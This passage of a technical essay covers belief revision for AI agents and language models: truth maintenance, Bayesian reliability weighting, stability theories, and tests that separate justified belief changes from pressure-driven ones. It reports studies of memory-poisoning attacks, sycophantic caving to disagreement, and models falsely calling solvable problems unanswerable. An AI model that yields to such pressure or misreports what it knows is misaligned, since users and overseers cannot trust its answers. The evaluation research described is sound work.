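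Most of this is Doyle's scheme with the reasons reconstructed afterward, and Wang and colleagues credit him for the propagation step. The two schemes can give different results when a belief has two sources. Suppose the camera and the guard both reported a closed door before StateGraph examined the links. The belief would survive the loss of either report, so both links are weak. If the camera's report fails and then the guard's, the table gives "uncertain", although the belief has lost all its support. Doyle's module would have marked it "out". To detect the loss of support, StateGraph would need to re-examine the guard's link after the camera's report failed.

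To test StateGraph, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 cases and labelled which entries each change should affect. They compared it with their own reimplementation of CUPMem, the prototype memory that Chao and colleagues built alongside STALE. They used an F1 score, which rises when a system finds more of the affected entries and falls when it flags unaffected ones. StateGraph scored 6.9 percentage points higher on entries one step away from the change and 26.0 points higher on entries three or more steps away.

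StateGraph's lead grows on longer chains, as one would expect if explicit links matter more there. But its designers also wrote the test cases and defined the labels in terms of the dependencies that StateGraph looks for. There are only 50 cases in total, and fewer still with the longest chains. Wang and colleagues call the results initial evidence, which is fair. They report that StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for an ordinary similarity search and 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds for CUPMem.

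Much of that work goes into recovering premises the assistant could have recorded when it drew its conclusions. For example, when it concludes that a review at three is feasible, it has just read that the user is free on Friday afternoon. A builder who controls the program that writes to memory can store the premise with the conclusion and ask the counterfactual question only about entries that arrived without a premise.

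### Reasons for trusting a source

Instead of marking entries as in or out, a memory can give each possible value a probability. Singh (2026) studied one such memory, Nous, in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*. For each attribute of each person or thing, Nous stores a probability for every value observed so far and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each new observation.

When Singh replaced Bayes' rule with overwriting, which always keeps the latest value, accuracy did not fall on three conversations from LoCoMo, a standard test with questions about long dialogues. He explains that ordinary conversations seldom contain contradictory evidence from unreliable sources.

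The formula itself also makes the two methods behave alike. Nous assumes by default that an observation is right with probability 0.99. Suppose the robot gives C1 a probability of 0.9 and C2 a probability of 0.1, and somebody says that the code is C2. The new probability of C2 is

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

A single remark has reversed the robot's opinion, much as overwriting would. If the robot gave the speaker a reliability of 0.6 instead, the same calculation would yield

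(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

and the robot would go on believing C1. It would also have moved slightly towards C2, so several independent reports could still change its mind.

Singh found the same pattern in a test he built around contradictions and outdated facts. Once Nous had an estimate of each observation's reliability, it scored 100, compared with 67 for overwriting and 90 for a language model that read the raw memory. Most of the gain came from resisting bad information.

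He first estimated reliability from the wording, so that "I think it might be C2" counted for less than "it is C2". This was easy to exploit, since a false statement in a confident tone received a reliability of 0.96. He then rated the source as well and used the lower of the two ratings, so that an untrusted source gains nothing by sounding sure. Attacks that flooded the memory with false messages never succeeded against this version but always succeeded against simpler memories.

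The defence fails if the memory no longer records where a claim came from. Suppose a stranger tells the assistant that the code is C9, the assistant includes this in a summary, and a program stores the summary as the assistant's own conclusion. The program then rates C9 by the assistant's reliability instead of the stranger's. To prevent this, the program has to keep the original source attached through every summary and inference, which amounts to a chain of justifications. Singh describes this requirement but did not implement it.

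### Outdated, uncertain and unknown

None of these systems has a status for "unknown" that is separate from "outdated" and "uncertain".

StateGraph comes closest to recording that something is unknown. It has five statuses: current, stale, uncertain, historical and needs-recompute. "Uncertain" marks an existing entry, such as "the code is C1", that may not be valid. If the assistant never had the code, there is no entry to mark. STALE tests only beliefs that once had a definite value. The study of obsolete facts uses "unknown" as a category for scoring the models' answers and never stores it in the memory.

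Nous can include "unknown" among an attribute's possible values. In Singh's example, a person's employer is Sarvam AI with probability 0.87, Google with 0.08 and "unknown" with 0.05. This does not work as a record of ignorance, because Nous gradually moves an attribute's probabilities towards equality when there is no new evidence. After long enough, each of the three values would have a probability of one third, so "unknown" would be no more probable than Google even when the memory had no information left. A robot that learned the code years ago and one that never learned it could also end up with the same probabilities, and only the log of past changes would distinguish them.

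Nous's results also include many false reports of ignorance. The language model declined to answer 154 of 841 simple factual questions even though it had been given relevant material. In 92 of those cases, the material contained at least 70% of the words in the correct answer.

The robot should act differently at the keypad in each of the three conditions. If its code is outdated because somebody has reset the lock, it should ask for the new code instead of entering the old one. If it is unsure of the code, trying it once may be the quickest check. If it never had a code, it has nothing to try and needs to know where it has already looked for one.

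A builder could store the missing record in a memory like StateGraph as an ordinary entry: keypad, code, value "unknown", status current. The plan to ring the bell would then have a strict link to that entry. When the technician gives the code, the new value replaces "unknown", the link fails and the program drops the plan, much as it does with an out-list. This works only if the program also catches messages that settle the code without mentioning it, just as the closed door settled the code for the robot that knew staff always leave doors with code C2 open.

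## Measuring how much evidence a belief can withstand

Two robots have the entry "the door is closed" in memory. One glanced at the door once in poor light, and the other has checked it every minute for an hour. Doyle's module labels both entries "in", yet a single report that the door is open should weaken the first robot's belief much more than the second's. Probability can express this difference, but only with more than one number per belief.

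### How a probability should change

Write P(p) for the probability an agent gives to p, and P(p | E) for the probability it gives to p on the supposition that E is true:

P(p | E) = P(p and E) / P(E)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the most important rule of inference for Bayesians is conditionalization. Under this rule, when an agent becomes certain of E and learns nothing else, its new probability for p should equal its old probability for p given E, written P(p | E).

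Suppose the robot at the keypad gives C1 and C2 a probability of 0.5 each. Staff tend to leave doors with code C2 open, so the robot expects a closed door with probability 0.8 if the code is C1 and 0.4 if it is C2.

| What the robot sees | Probability of seeing it | New probability of C1 |
|---|---|---|
| The door is closed | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 |
| The door is open | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

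If the robot thought the door was equally likely to be closed with either code, the door and the code would be independent, and the probability of C1 would stay at 0.5 whether the robot saw the door open or closed. In general, evidence independent of p does not change the probability of p. AGM needs Parikh's extra condition to protect beliefs on unrelated topics, whereas here the protection follows from the definition of P(p | E). The builder still has to tell the program which facts are independent.

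The robot's current probability for p must equal the expected value of its probability after the next observation. Here, the average of the two new probabilities, weighted by how likely the robot is to reach each, is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the probability it started with. The same is true in general because P(E) × P(p | E) equals P(p and E), and adding P(p and E) over everything the robot might see gives P(p).

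This rule allows large changes. A robot about to fetch the code from a reliable database expects its probability of 0.5 to become 0 or 1, and those outcomes average 0.5. The rule excludes changes whose direction the robot can predict. If the robot can tell that C1 will be at 0.7 tomorrow whatever happens, either it already has grounds for 0.7 and should change the value now, or it has no grounds and the change will be unjustified.

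The memory Nous gradually moves an attribute's probabilities towards equality when no evidence arrives. This can be right for beliefs about the attribute's current value, but not for beliefs about its value on a past date. Suppose that on Monday the robot gives 0.9 to "the code is C1", and there is a 10% chance that staff will reset the keypad that night, with C1 and C2 equally likely after a reset. The probability that Tuesday's code is C1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. If the robot hears nothing overnight, its probability that the current code is C1 should therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.86. This doesn't break the rule, because Monday's code and Tuesday's code are the subjects of different propositions, and the robot already gave 0.86 to the second on Monday. But its probability for "on Monday the code was C1" should stay at 0.9, and a program that lets this dated entry decay as well is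 changing it spuriously.

A builder can look for such faults by logging probabilities and averaging their changes over many entries. A steady drift may indicate a fault, but it can also come from poor starting probabilities, because the expected value in the rule is based on the robot's own probabilities. For example, if a robot starts every door at 0.5 for C1 in a building where most doors use C1, its probabilities will drift upwards as it learns the codes, even though each change is a proper response to evidence. Averaging also misses some faults, such as a routine that randomly raises and lowers probabilities by equal amounts, because the changes cancel out.

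### How the same 0.5 can be fragile or firm

Two agents are about to watch a coin being tossed, and both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. The first agent knows nothing about the coin and has a uniform prior, under which every bias from always tails to always heads is equally likely. The second has a Beta(50,50) prior, which puts nearly all the probability on biases between 0.4 and 0.6.

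A Beta(a, b) prior works like a pair of counts. After h heads and t tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), so the two agents respond very differently to the same tosses:

| | Uniform prior | Beta(50,50) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one head | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| After three heads | 4/5 = 0.8 | 53/103 ≈ 0.515 |
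| Heads in a row needed to reach 0.9 | 8 | 400 |

Both agents obey the expectation rule, since a first toss of tails would lower each one's probability by as much as heads would raise it. They differ in *resilience*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms's term for how little a probability moves when evidence of a given kind comes in. A related idea from John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) is the *weight of evidence*, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. The probability itself reflects the balance of that evidence.

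More weight usually makes a belief more resilient, but not always. Keynes thought weight grew with every relevant piece of evidence. Later writers questioned this, because new evidence can show that the old evidence was worth less than it seemed. If the robot that watched the door for an hour learns that its camera was repeating a single frame, it has gained evidence, but its belief is much less resilient. Resilience also depends on the kind of evidence. The robot's belief could withstand another look at the door, but perhaps not a report from the technician.

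Records of ignorance differ in the same way. Suppose two robots both store "I do not know" and a probability of 0.5 for whether the door will be open at nine tomorrow. The first has never recorded the door's state at nine, so a few mornings of watching could teach it a lot. The second has watched for 98 mornings and found the door open on 49 of them. Its uniform prior has become Beta(50,50), and another morning will barely change its estimate, so it should ask who opens the door instead. The planner can distinguish the two robots' records only if the builder also stores the counts of open and closed mornings.

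### Turning probabilities into beliefs

A planner often needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the robot knows the code or has to ask for it. The simplest method is to choose a threshold t and count p as believed if and only if P(p) is at least t. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke.

In practice, the rule works badly when the probability is near the threshold. Suppose t is 0.9 and the robot is reading the code from a label with an unsteady camera. Over four seconds, its probability for C1 goes 0.905, 0.896, 0.903, 0.898. The memory switches between "known" and "not known", and each switch either sends the robot towards reception or calls it back. If the changes come from camera noise, every switch is spurious. Even if the changes reflect real evidence, the robot makes no progress because it keeps turning around.

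A thermostat avoids rapid switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at another. The robot could likewise start to believe p when its probability reaches 0.95 and stop only when it falls below 0.85. Small noise then wouldn't make the belief flip back and forth. But at 0.9, whether the robot believes p would depend on whether it already did, and it would keep some beliefs longer than it would with a single threshold.

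Using two thresholds does not guarantee consistent beliefs, however. Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of twenty doors is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. Each door is then closed with probability 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot believes of each door that it is closed, and it also believes that one of them is open. These beliefs are inconsistent, even though each is reasonable on its own.

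### Leitgeb's stability theory

In *The Stability of Belief* (2017), the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both probability and logic in his account of belief. On this account, a rational agent's beliefs are the propositions whose probability is stably high. He calls the main requirement the Humean thesis, after David Hume. In the version that *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes, a believed proposition must keep a high probability when the agent supposes any proposition it does not disbelieve.

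Leitgeb's lecture slides, *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, define the underlying property for any threshold r. A set of worlds S is stable if

P(S | Y) > r for every Y that overlaps S and has a probability above zero.

In this example, r = 1/2 and a keypad's code is C1, C2 or C3. The robot must determine whether it may believe "the code is C1 or C2". The table shows the probability of this proposition after each thing the robot might learn.

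| What the robot learns | C1 0.40, C2 0.35, C3 0.25 | C1 0.40, C2 0.30, C3 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| The code is not C3 | 1 | 1 |
| The code is not C2 | 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57 |
| The code is not C1 | 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |

In the first case the probability stays above one half throughout, so "C1 or C2" is stable. In the second the probability falls to exactly one half when C1 is ruled out, so "C1 or C2" is not stable, and the robot may believe only that the code is one of the three. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would have believed "C1 or C2" in both cases.

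The worst news for S is that the code is either its least likely member or something outside S. A set with probability below 1 is therefore stable at r = 1/2 if and only if each of its worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside it together. The first case meets this condition because 0.35 is more than 0.25, but the second does not because both probabilities are 0.30. For a higher r, each world in the set has to be more than r / (1 − r) times as probable as all those outside together, which is nine times at r = 0.9.

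The twenty doors no longer produce a contradiction. Any set that leaves out a door contains worlds with probability 0.05, and the worlds outside it have a total probability of at least 0.05, so it is not stable. The robot believes that one of the twenty doors is open but has no belief about which one.

A carefully chosen threshold can also give consistent, closed beliefs. In the first case, a threshold of 0.7 admits "C1 or C2" (0.75) but excludes "C1 or C3" (0.65) and "C2 or C3" (0.60), so no beliefs conflict. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) points out that stability at the same threshold is a stronger requirement. If C1 is ruled out, the probability of "C1 or C2" falls to 0.58, which is below the threshold.

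### What stability protects against

Leitgeb's condition covers only news that is compatible with all the agent's beliefs together, not just with the one being tested, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses. Suppose the 0.25 in the first case is split into 0.05 for C3 and 0.20 for a fourth code, C4. "C1 or C2" is still stable, so the robot also believes the weaker sentence "the code is not C4", which has probability 0.80. If the robot learns that the code is C3 or C4, the probability of "the code is not C4" drops to 0.20. This drop does not count against the belief, because the robot already disbelieved "C3 or C4".

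The stable sets give the robot a fallback for such surprises because they lie one inside another, which ranks the possible worlds by plausibility. Two stable sets can't each contain a world that the other lacks, because each of those worlds would have to be more probable than the other. With four codes at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the stable sets are the first code alone, the first two, the first three and all four. The Humean thesis lets the robot take any of these as its strongest belief. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* explains that the stricter *stability rule* has an agent believe as many high-probability propositions as stability allows, so here the robot would believe that the first code is right.

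The theory doesn't solve the problem of the unsteady camera. If codes C1, C2 and C3 have probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, "C1 or C2" is stable, but at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 it is not. A robot whose estimates vary by one percentage point will gain and lose the belief, just as it did near a threshold. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) notes that, despite the name, Leitgeb's conditions relate probabilities, possibilities and thresholds at a single moment. They protect a belief against evidence that the robot conditions on, not against noise in the probabilities themselves. A builder who adopts the theory should still require a margin, for example by keeping "C1 or C2" until C2 has become clearly less probable than C3.

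Applying the thesis both before and after a message doesn't guarantee that the belief persists, either. An agent that learns something it had not disbelieved may suspend judgement about what it believed before. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* observes, it cannot go on to believe the opposite, since the opposite would need a probability above one half. If the builder wants the robot to keep the belief, the program needs a further rule, such as keeping every belief that is still stable.

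*Belief Revision from Probability* goes further and denies that rational belief should be stable in anything like Leitgeb's sense. For someone building such a machine, the more immediate question is how to choose the worlds.

### Dependence on how the possibilities are divided

The main objection to the theory is that an agent's beliefs can change when somebody describes the same situation in more detail. Return to the codes at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, where the robot believes "C1 or C2". The builder now adds the state of the door, which is open or closed with equal probability and has nothing to do with the code. Each world splits in two:

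| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C2 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| C3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

"C1 or C2" still has a probability of 0.75, but its least likely worlds now have 0.175 each, against a total of 0.25 for the worlds outside it. If the robot learned that *either* the code is C2 and the door is open *or* the code is C3, the probability of "C1 or C2" would fall to 0.175 / 0.425 ≈ 0.41. The theory counts every combination of worlds as something the robot could learn, even if nobody is likely to send that message, so the belief is no longer stable. No other set that leaves out a world is stable either, and the robot ends up with no belief about the code because somebody added a column for the door. It has received no evidence, so the change is spurious.

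Leitgeb defends this dependence. He holds that an agent's beliefs, unlike the probabilities it assigns, depend on context, including which distinctions matter to the question at hand. A robot deciding which code to enter does not need to distinguish between states of the door, so it should divide the possibilities by code and will then believe "C1 or C2".

This is a reasonable way to use the theory, but it causes a problem when the robot stores its answers. If the robot asks about each of the twenty doors separately, it considers two possibilities each time, closed at 0.95 and open at 0.05, and "closed" is stable for every door. If a program then stores all twenty answers in one memory with "exactly one door is open", the stored beliefs contradict each other again. A builder who accepts Leitgeb's reply therefore has to store each belief with the set of possibilities the robot used, and must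 not combine beliefs from different sets without recalculating.

Rott argues in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that Leitgeb's theory may also be too sceptical for real life. According to Douven and Rott, he calculated how likely a random probability distribution is to produce an informative belief set. A similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly, which rejects a possibility when it is much less probable than the most probable one, did much better than Leitgeb's.

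Suppose C1 has a probability of 0.40 and twelve other codes have 0.05 each. Under Leitgeb's theory, the robot believes only that the code is one of the thirteen. Under Lin and Kelly's rule with a cut-off of five to one, it rejects the other twelve and believes that the code is C1, although that belief is more likely than not to be wrong. Leitgeb's scepticism looks like the safer fault when the keypad locks after a few wrong codes and the robot can ask someone. It would be the worse fault for a robot that has nobody to ask and must act on its best guess.

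### A graded measure for language models

Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so a belief that fails on one supposition out of a thousand counts the same as one that fails on all of them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replace it with a proportion. For a statement P that a model believes, the graded stability γ(P) is

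γ(P) = (number of non-disbeliefs x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of non-disbeliefs x)

Here x ranges over every statement other than P that the model believes or suspends judgement on. If support for P stays above the threshold t for 900 of 1,000 such statements, γ(P) is 0.9. In the paper's example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

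A language model has no list of its beliefs, so Dies and colleagues estimate them with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it processes a statement. They trained the probe on statements labelled true, false or neither. The "neither" statements concern invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. For a new statement, the probe gives a probability for each label. They count the statement as a belief if "true" has the highest probability, a disbelief if "false" does, and suspended judgement if "neither" does. The threshold t is the lowest "true" probability among a model's beliefs, and it fell between about 0.36 and 0.56 for the models they studied. A second probe estimates Pr(P | x) from the model's activations on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

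The experiments covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, all released between February 2024 and March 2025. The statements were about where cities are, what drugs treat, and what words mean.

| | City locations | Drug uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average graded stability (median model) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation in stability that plain probability explains (median model) | 46% | 39% | 47% |
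| Models in which less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Plain probability therefore explains less than half of the differences in stability. Some of the remainder is systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. The correlation was positive for 99% of model pairs but modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. Dies and colleagues caution that all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe, so the shared pattern could come from the wording or the measurement as well as from how the models' beliefs fit together.

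The last row of the table comes from a behavioural test that used pairs of beliefs with almost the same probability but different stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and was then challenged three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". The test measured how much the probability of the model's first answer moved at each step. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain (83.3%). The challenges contain no evidence about cities or drugs, so a large movement may be a spurious change.

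But the effect is small and uncertain. The median difference was between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations, was entirely above zero in 11, and was entirely below zero in one. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident when challenged is counted as having moved. Dies and colleagues take the result as evidence that stability captures something beyond probability, but not as a rule for predicting how a model will behave in conversation.

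The second probe also may not measure conditional probability. In its training data, "Given x, P" is labeled true only if P is true and x is not false. Suppose P has a probability of 0.8 and an unrelated x has a 0.4 chance of being false. Then Pr(P | x) is still 0.8, but the probability that P is true and x is not false is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below the threshold for many of the models. Doubt about x can therefore lower the score for P. This matters because nearly all the statements in the city test are about other cities, and conditioning on those should change almost nothing.

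Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their main estimate is not the standard conditional probability, so they also tried one that corrects for this. With the second estimate, stability scores bunched close to 1 in all three domains, and the less stable belief moved more in 26 of the 36 combinations, down from 30 with the main estimate. The two estimates ranked a model's beliefs in a similar order, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular score. One of the two alternative probes gave less consistent results. In versions of the models without instruction training, the link to behaviour nearly disappeared.

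They also describe the probe's outputs as estimates from the model's internal representations, not direct readings of what the model believes. The probe learned "neither", its category for suspended judgement, from invented names, while every real city was labelled "true" or "false" even if the model knew nothing about it. The category is therefore closer to "I have never heard of this" than to the robot's "the code is C1 or C2, and I do not know which".

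A model that held to a false statement against all evidence would score close to 1, so a high score does not show that a belief is good. Dies and colleagues advise against trying to maximise stability. A builder with access to a model's activations could more safely use the ranking to decide which answers to check first against an outside source.

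## Testing whether a language model changes its beliefs for the right reasons

Suppose the robot's planner is a language model. The prompt describes the door, gives the two possible codes and asks which is right, and the model answers "I do not know". The builder wants the model to keep this answer when a visitor insists that the code is C2, and to change it when the technician supplies the code. The builder can't tell whether the model does both from a count of how often it changes its answer, because that count combines the two cases.

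### What counts as a belief in a language model

Unlike a memory kept outside the model, a language model has no entries that a program can read. What it learned in training is spread over billions of numerical parameters, which normally stay fixed during a conversation. Only the context, the text that the model processes before it answers, changes. If a model "changes its belief" halfway through a conversation, the same parameters have produced a different answer after different text.

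Some researchers equate a model's beliefs with its answers and actions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, call the model's answer to a two-way question its "stated belief". They also give it tasks in which each available action implies a view. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The two measures can give different results. After GPT-5 had researched political topics on the web, 1.7% of its stated beliefs had changed, compared with 9.9% of its actions.

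Others use a probe to classify the model's internal activations, as in the work on graded stability. The result can depend heavily on the probe. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained two kinds of probe after adding random, meaningless activations to the examples labelled "true". They then counted the true word definitions that each probe no longer classified as true. Across the same 21 language models, they report about 5% for one probe and about 79% for the other. They attribute the higher figure to that probe's reliance on averages, which is plausible, but someone who had used only that probe would have concluded that the models believed almost nothing firmly.

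Researchers have not agreed on a standard for when a probe has found a belief. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that the representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model. The last requirement is the hardest to establish because activations can carry information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

A builder can run a useful test without settling this dispute. For the test, a model counts as believing p if it answers p in most runs, across several wordings and in contexts that have no bearing on p. This definition describes how the model tends to answer, and the robot will act on those answers.

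### Matched conditions

The test has three steps:

1. Ask the question several times in fresh sessions, with different wordings, and record the usual answer. "I do not know" must be a possible answer.
2. Copy the session once for each condition and add one message. Keep the messages as similar as possible in length, tone and speaker.
3. Ask again in a new wording that does not repeat the earlier answer.

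For the keypad, the conditions could be these:

| Condition | Added message | What should happen to "I do not know the code" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | None | It stays |
| Unrelated text | A paragraph about the building's lifts | It stays |
| Bare disagreement | "I think it is C1. Are you sure you don't know?" | It stays |
| Weak evidence | The door is closed, which is twice as likely with C1 as with C2 | It stays, but the probability of C1 rises from 0.5 to 0.67 |
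| Decisive evidence | The lock's own settings list C1 | It changes to C1 |
| Valid derivation | "This door is in the north corridor, and every door there uses C1, so the code is C1" | It changes to C1 |

The derivation condition needs its own set of prompts, which contain both premises but which the model first answered with "I do not know" because it had not combined them. In the other conditions, the first answer has to be correct given the information in the prompt. Otherwise, if a model rechecks a wrong answer after bare disagreement and corrects it, the test would count a valid inference as a spurious change.

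The builder should also include an invalid derivation of the same length, because a model that accepts any text containing "so" and "therefore" will pass a test that contains only valid derivations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT, after solving a problem, accepted an often absurd critique of its solution on 22% to over 70% of items, depending on the benchmark.

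Bare disagreement is the hardest condition to write, because another person's opinion is usually some evidence. *Resist and Update* (2026) solves this by stating how reliable the user is. Each test item has a hidden yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely at the start. As in the memory Nous, the reliability determines how far a claim should move the probability. If the reliability is 0.9, the probability of the user's answer should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If the reliability is 0.5, the probability should not change. The same sentence can therefore be evidence in one copy of the session and only pressure in another. In the keypad example, the prompt could state that the visitor is guessing.

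Stating reliabilities makes a conversation artificial. *Pander Score* (2026) uses more natural questions and tries to keep evidence out of them. Its propositions cover topics on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model does not, and a filter removes prompts that still contain new evidence.

Tests should also control for the speaker. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) presents the same evidence once as "a reference note" and once after the words "I think". If a model accepts the evidence only when it is called a note, it is responding to the label. *BeliefScope* (2026) argues that earlier studies of user influence usually kept the evidence fixed, so they could not separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure when both were present.

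A test that uses weak evidence should ask the model for a probability as well as an answer, because such evidence should change its belief only slightly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured belief changes in decibans, a scale on which doubling the odds is a change of about 3. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting evidence and lowered it after refuting evidence, but the size of the change differed a great deal between models given the same evidence, which a test that checks only direction would miss.

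### Scoring the two errors

The spurious-change rate is the share of items on which the model changed its answer although the added message did not justify a change. The missed-change rate is the share on which the message did justify a change and the model did not reach the right answer. Here are invented results for three models, with 100 items in each condition. In the rows for decisive evidence and derivations, only changes to the right code count.

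| Changed answers out of 100 | Model that never changes | Model that follows every hint | More typical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bare disagreement | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Weak evidence | 0 | 100 | 16 |
| Decisive evidence | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Valid derivation | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| **Spurious-change rate** | 0 / 300 = 0% | 200 / 300 = 67% | 54 / 300 = 18% |
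| **Missed-change rate** | 200 / 200 = 100% | 0 / 200 = 0% | 30 / 200 = 15% |

The model that never changes has a perfect spurious-change rate but fails every item where it should have learned something. A combined score would hide this. If we leave out the row with nothing added, that model and the model that follows every hint both respond correctly on 300 of 500 items (60%), though they have opposite faults. The builder could also raise the unchanging model's score just by adding more conditions in which nothing should change.

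Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some answers change without any cause. For the third model, this happened on 6 items out of 100. Some of the 30 changes after bare disagreement would therefore have happened anyway. If disagreement itself changes a share e of the answers, and 6% of the rest change by chance, then

0.30 = e + (1 − e) × 0.06, so e = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 0.26

The same correction lowers the overall spurious-change rate from 18% to about 13%. The 6% rate of chance changes is still a fault, because the robot changes its answer to the same question for no reason. But pressure did not cause these changes, so the builder needs a different fix, such as taking the majority answer of several runs. For missed changes, the correction applies only to answers that reach the right code by luck. If 3 of the 6 chance changes did so, the missed-change rate for decisive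 evidence rises from 10% to 10.3%.

A hundred items is also a small sample. With 30 changes out of 100, the true rate could be from 22% to 40%, and the difference between 8 changes after unrelated text and 6 after nothing could easily be due to chance. It helps to use the same questions in every condition and compare the answers item by item.

### When the prompt produces the "I do not know"

The test starts with the model answering "I do not know", but the way the question is asked can cause that answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems whose premises settle whether a conclusion is true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 69.4% of the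 problems in one of the two datasets. Adding the option made little difference on ordinary four-option exam questions.

The models' choice of "Unknown" depended little on the word itself. When Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Cerulean", the models picked that almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option and asked the models again about the problems they had abstained on. The models got about 66% right, and Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but denied it. I think this overstates the result, because guessing between two options would get 50% right. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the problems and guesses the rest, then k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.66, so k is 0.32. Under this assumption, about a third of the abstentions concealed an answer the model had, and the rest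 were honest.

In 40.6% of the abstentions, a separate classifier found that the model's written reasoning had reached the correct conclusion before the model answered "Unknown". When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their abstentions, the models described the problem as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although every problem had an answer. A model's explanation of why it does not know is therefore weak evidence about whether the information is enough to answer the question.

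Abstentions also vary between runs. When Ling and colleagues repeated the problems three times, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of those where they had abstained before. That is far more than chance would produce if the runs were independent, but on the remaining third the models dropped "Unknown" at least once without receiving any new information. Researchers who test the effect of pressure without a repeat condition would wrongly attribute those changes to the pressure.

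Free-text answers avoid the extra option but need a rule for what counts as "I do not know". Suppose the robot answers "Most likely C1, but I can't be sure". *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts a hedged best guess as an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, so it might count the same sentence as abstention. The builder has to choose one rule and use it both before and after the message. For the keypad, it seems better to count a hedged guess as an answer, because a planner that receives "most likely C1" may well enter C1.

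### Changes over a long context

Geng and colleagues tested whether models change their answers after long discussions or a lot of reading. They asked a question, gave the model a task that filled its context, and asked the question again. They called a change from one of two answers to the other a "shift".

In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides for ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns, and each pair of models debated every topic three times. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B each changed about 25%. All of these models now have successors.

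The 54.7% may include justified changes, because moral dilemmas have no answer key and a model that hears a good argument it had not considered may be right to change its answer. Geng and colleagues also chose questions on which models often disagree, so the figure is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would treat questions in general. The percentages also include changes that would occur if the model answered twice with nothing in between, which could be frequent on finely balanced dilemmas.

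A second experiment gives a better idea of how much of the movement was justified. One model tried to persuade another using a single method, such as giving relevant facts, describing what most people think ("norms"), or citing support from high-status people ("elite cues").

| Changed stated beliefs | Facts | Norms | Elite cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
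| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.2% |

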